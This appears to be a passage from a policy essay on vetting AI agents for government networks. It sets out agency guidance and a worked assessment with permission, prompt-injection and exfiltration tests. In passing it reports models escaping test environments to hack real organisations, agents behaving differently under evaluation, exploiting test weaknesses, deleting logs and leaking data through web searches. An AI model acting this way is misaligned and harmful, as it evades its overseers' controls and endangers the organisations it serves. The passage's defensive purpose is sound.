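| Behaviour | The agent does its task in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to install patches and "clean up" firewall logs deletes the logs |
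| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which part caused an action | Several agents jointly approve a mistaken payment |

They mainly advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a simpler solution, such as dropping a pointless process, would work instead.

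The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still developing and that results can change with small differences in wording or scenario. They say these limits can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. Organisations should therefore assume that agents may act unexpectedly, and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

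If nobody can reliably test an AI agent, an organisation can hardly know which tasks are low-risk for it. The organisation can instead judge the risk from the agent's permissions, which an assessor can check, without relying on the agent to behave well. Permissions limit the harm an agent can do however its software behaves, and assessors could have relied on the Furby's tiny memory chip in the same way in 1998. The limit holds only if somebody draws up the list of permissions carefully. One of the guidance's examples of excessive access is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings.

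### The order to move faster

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

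The memo still requires rigorous evaluation, and it gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard evaluation methods. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had said it feared this from Anthropic, and a rule covering every supplier is a better response than labelling one company.

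The memo and the May guidance are hard to follow at the same time. The memo calls for AI in "highly-consequential missions", while the guidance limits agents to work of little consequence. An NSA official has to follow both, and was given four months to standardise tests that the NSA had just helped to describe as immature. Because the memo never mentions AI agents, an agency can partly reconcile the two by adopting new models quickly but giving them permissions slowly. An analyst can get much of the benefit by asking a powerful model questions, without giving the model an account on any system.

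### When the agent escapes the test

Testing an agent can cause an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) followed in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, and calls the agents "super intelligence", the term the US government now prefers. Testers should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list, pass the traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to stop the agent quickly. They should also expect agents to often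 find and exploit weaknesses in the test environment. The guidance also recommends outside auditors. Johnson reports that it recommends executives help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

The agencies define a control incident as a significant action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. The NSA's (2026) examples include moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems and exploiting vulnerabilities to gain access. The definition leaves out prompt injection because an agent obeying an attacker's planted text has received an instruction. EchoLeak, which used prompt injection, would therefore have been a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident.

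That distinction is useful for finding the cause of an incident, but the people on duty may not be able to make it for days. If an agent sends a personnel file to an outside address, they need one procedure that stops the agent whether planted text or its own mistake was responsible.

### A vetting worked through

Suppose a government department with 2,000 staff wants an AI agent on its unclassified network. The agent would read each employee's email and files, answer questions about them, search the web, draft and send replies, and arrange meetings through another company's scheduling tool. The model would run on a commercial cloud that the department has already approved. The assessor would begin with the five questions that apply to any device.

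| Device question | Evidence required | Result that means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What can it pick up? | A list of the mailboxes and folders it can open; searches for planted files from an ordinary employee's account | It finds a file the employee has no right to open |
| Where does it process the text? | The host's technical documents; records of which servers handled the test requests | Any request goes to a server outside the approved cloud |
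| What does it keep? | Retention terms; questions about a made-up fact after its deletion date | The fact turns up again, or turns up in a colleague's answers |
| Where does it send data? | Traffic records from the department's network and from the host | It contacts an address that nobody can explain |
| Who could obtain the data? | Contracts; the law of the host's country; a list of administrators | A hostile government could compel the host, or one stolen password opens everything |

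The agent passes, but when answering its first question it finds a spreadsheet of staff salaries that someone shared with the whole department six years ago. Every employee technically had permission to open the file, but nobody had ever come across it. Because the agent searches every folder in seconds, old mistakes in file permissions become a real risk, and the department has to clean up its shared folders before using the agent.

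For a phone or a fitness band, the vetting would now be over. For an agent there are five more questions.

| Agent question | Evidence required | Result that means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | A full list of its permissions; testers' attempts to make it do each forbidden thing | It does one of them, or only its written instructions prevent it |
| Whose text does it read? | A list of sources and of who can write to each; tests with harmless planted instructions | Nobody can say who writes to a source, or the department relies on a filter alone |
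| Where can data leave? | A list of every route out; an attempt to get a marked passage out by each | The passage gets out without an employee having seen and approved it |
| Who can change the model after approval? | The contract; a record identifying the installed version; a list of people who can replace it | The supplier can change the model, its instructions or its tools without the department's approval |
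| Can staff trace and undo its actions? | A drill in which one team reconstructs and reverses another team's test actions | The team cannot trace an action, or cannot reverse one that nobody approved beforehand |

The agent's instructions tell it never to delete files. Testers send it 20 differently worded requests to delete a folder, and it declines 19 and complies with one. That one deletion is enough to refuse approval, and rewording the instruction would not change the result. The department has to remove the agent's permission to delete files, so that the file system rejects any attempt. The agent had also been working under each employee's login. The department gives the agent its own identity, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, and the system checks its permissions at every action instead of only at start-up.

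The agent reads text from more people than the department expected. Anyone can write an email or a web page, contractors can write in some shared folders, and outsiders can put text in calendar invitations. The testers plant 300 harmless instructions in these places, and the agent follows three.

An attacker can keep sending planted instructions to an AI agent until one gets past its filter. If the filter stops 99 per cent of them and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 messages has a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. With a filter ten times as good, the chance is still 26 per cent. The assessor therefore has to assume that planted instructions will sometimes succeed, and ask what they could achieve.

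**Where can data leave?** The agent could put a secret in an email or in the description of a meeting it invites an outsider to. Data can also leave through a web search, because the search terms go to another company, or through links and images in an answer, as EchoLeak showed. In the test, a marked passage from an internal file leaves in a web search. The testers find it only in the host's records, because the search started from the host's servers and doesn't appear in the department's own traffic records.

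The agent as proposed fails here because it combines access to private files, exposure to text written by outsiders, and ways to send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of leak. The department wants the agent for the first two, so it removes the third. The agent can no longer search the web, send messages or issue invitations, and its answers appear as plain text without links or images.

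An employee in a hurry may send a draft without reading it to the end, so when the agent drafts a reply to an outsider, the department lets it use only that correspondence, not internal files.

**Who can change the model after approval?** The host proposed installing new versions every month without notice. This test requires refusing that arrangement, which would also conflict with the June memo for a system that a national security mission depends on. The contract now fixes the version, and only two named officials in the department can replace it. The same rule covers the supplier's standing instructions to the model, since changing one paragraph of them can alter its behaviour as much as a new version can.

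**Can staff trace and undo its actions?** One team has the agent carry out 20 actions, and a second team reconstructs 18 of them from the logs. The other two took place inside the scheduling tool, which keeps its own records. The May guidance warns that tools may operate beyond an organisation's monitoring, and the department drops the scheduling tool. The logs are stored where the agent cannot write to them.

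Some actions cannot be fully undone. Nobody can recall a secret that an outsider has read, and in the Binance theft, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, well under half of the money. Irreversible actions therefore need a person's approval first. But people check less carefully when they have to approve too many actions. An employee asked to approve 60 actions a day at ten seconds each will spend ten minutes on it, and will probably stop reading the requests well before the last one.

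The department rejects the original proposal and approves a narrower agent that reads, answers and drafts. An outsider could still plant a false statement in a message, so that the agent's summary wrongly shows a deadline as moved or an invoice as approved. The agent cannot act on the false statement, but an employee might, so staff need to open the original message before doing anything important.

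Even the narrower agent may not be worth having, depending on what the files contain. In this invented example, the full agent saves each employee 18 minutes a day and the narrower one saves 15, for 220 days a year, with an employee's time valued at $50 an hour. The yearly chance of a serious leak is 1 in 10 with the full agent and 1 in 50 with the narrower one.

| Invented yearly figures | Full agent | Narrower agent | No agent |
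|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $6.6 million | $5.5 million | none |
| Expected loss if a leak would cost $50 million | $5 million | $1 million | none |
| Net result | $1.6 million gain | $4.5 million gain | none |
| Expected loss if a leak would cost $500 million | $50 million | $10 million | none |
| Net result | $43.4 million loss | $4.5 million loss | none |

The narrower agent is the best choice for an office with routine correspondence, but an office that holds something like the names of informants should have no agent. This broadly supports the six agencies' rule against using agents for sensitive tasks, though the agencies would probably bar them from more offices, since few government mailboxes contain nothing sensitive. It also takes the June memo into account, because refusing the agent in the routine office would give up $4.5 million a year.

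The chances of a leak are the least reliable figures in the table. If the narrower agent actually had a 1 in 8 chance of a leak, the routine office would lose money on it. A department that cannot estimate the chance can start with 50 people and add staff and permissions as it learns more, which is close to the gradual deployment the Australian Signals Directorate recommends.

### Renewing the approval

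An approval covers a particular model with particular tools and text sources. If any of these changes, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply, even if the product's name and interface stay the same.

A new tool can invalidate the vetting even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the supplier adds web page previews to the agent's answers. Showing a preview requires contacting the outside page, which reopens the route that the department closed. Testing the preview feature alone would not reveal the danger, which comes from combining it with the private files and the outside email.

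Replacing an agent's model can invalidate its vetting even if its tools stay the same. NIST measured a twelvefold gap between DeepSeek's R1 and leading American models, and a switch between models that far apart could turn three failures in 300 into 36. A more capable model may also find a route out that its predecessor missed. The October guidance tells testers to expect agents to exploit weaknesses, so a badly closed route may stay harmless only until the next version of the model.

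| What changes | What the department has to check again |
|---|---|
| The model, or the supplier's instructions to it | Forbidden actions, planted instructions, every route out |
| A tool, or a new feature in one | Permissions, routes out, logs |
| A source of text, such as a new shared folder | Who can write to it; planted instructions |
| The host, its owner or its retention terms | Processing, storage, and who could obtain the data |
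| Nothing, for a year | Planted instructions, because attackers' methods improve |

Renewing approval after a change takes time, which can delay security fixes. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers, with no action needed from customers. A department that tested every change for three weeks before accepting it would have stayed exposed for three weeks longer. The June memo could make such delays worse if officials read it strictly, because it bars suppliers from disabling or degrading a system without government approval, and an urgent fix may work by switching a feature off.

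The contract can settle this beforehand by letting the supplier switch off a feature at once, as long as it tells the department immediately, and by requiring a test before any change that adds a feature, tool or permission. The department also needs someone on duty with standing authority to suspend the agent without calling a meeting. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had found such intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and was urging tighter access controls and advance authorisation. The thieves at Binance needed four minutes for the first five wallets, so authority that takes an hour to obtain would have come too late.
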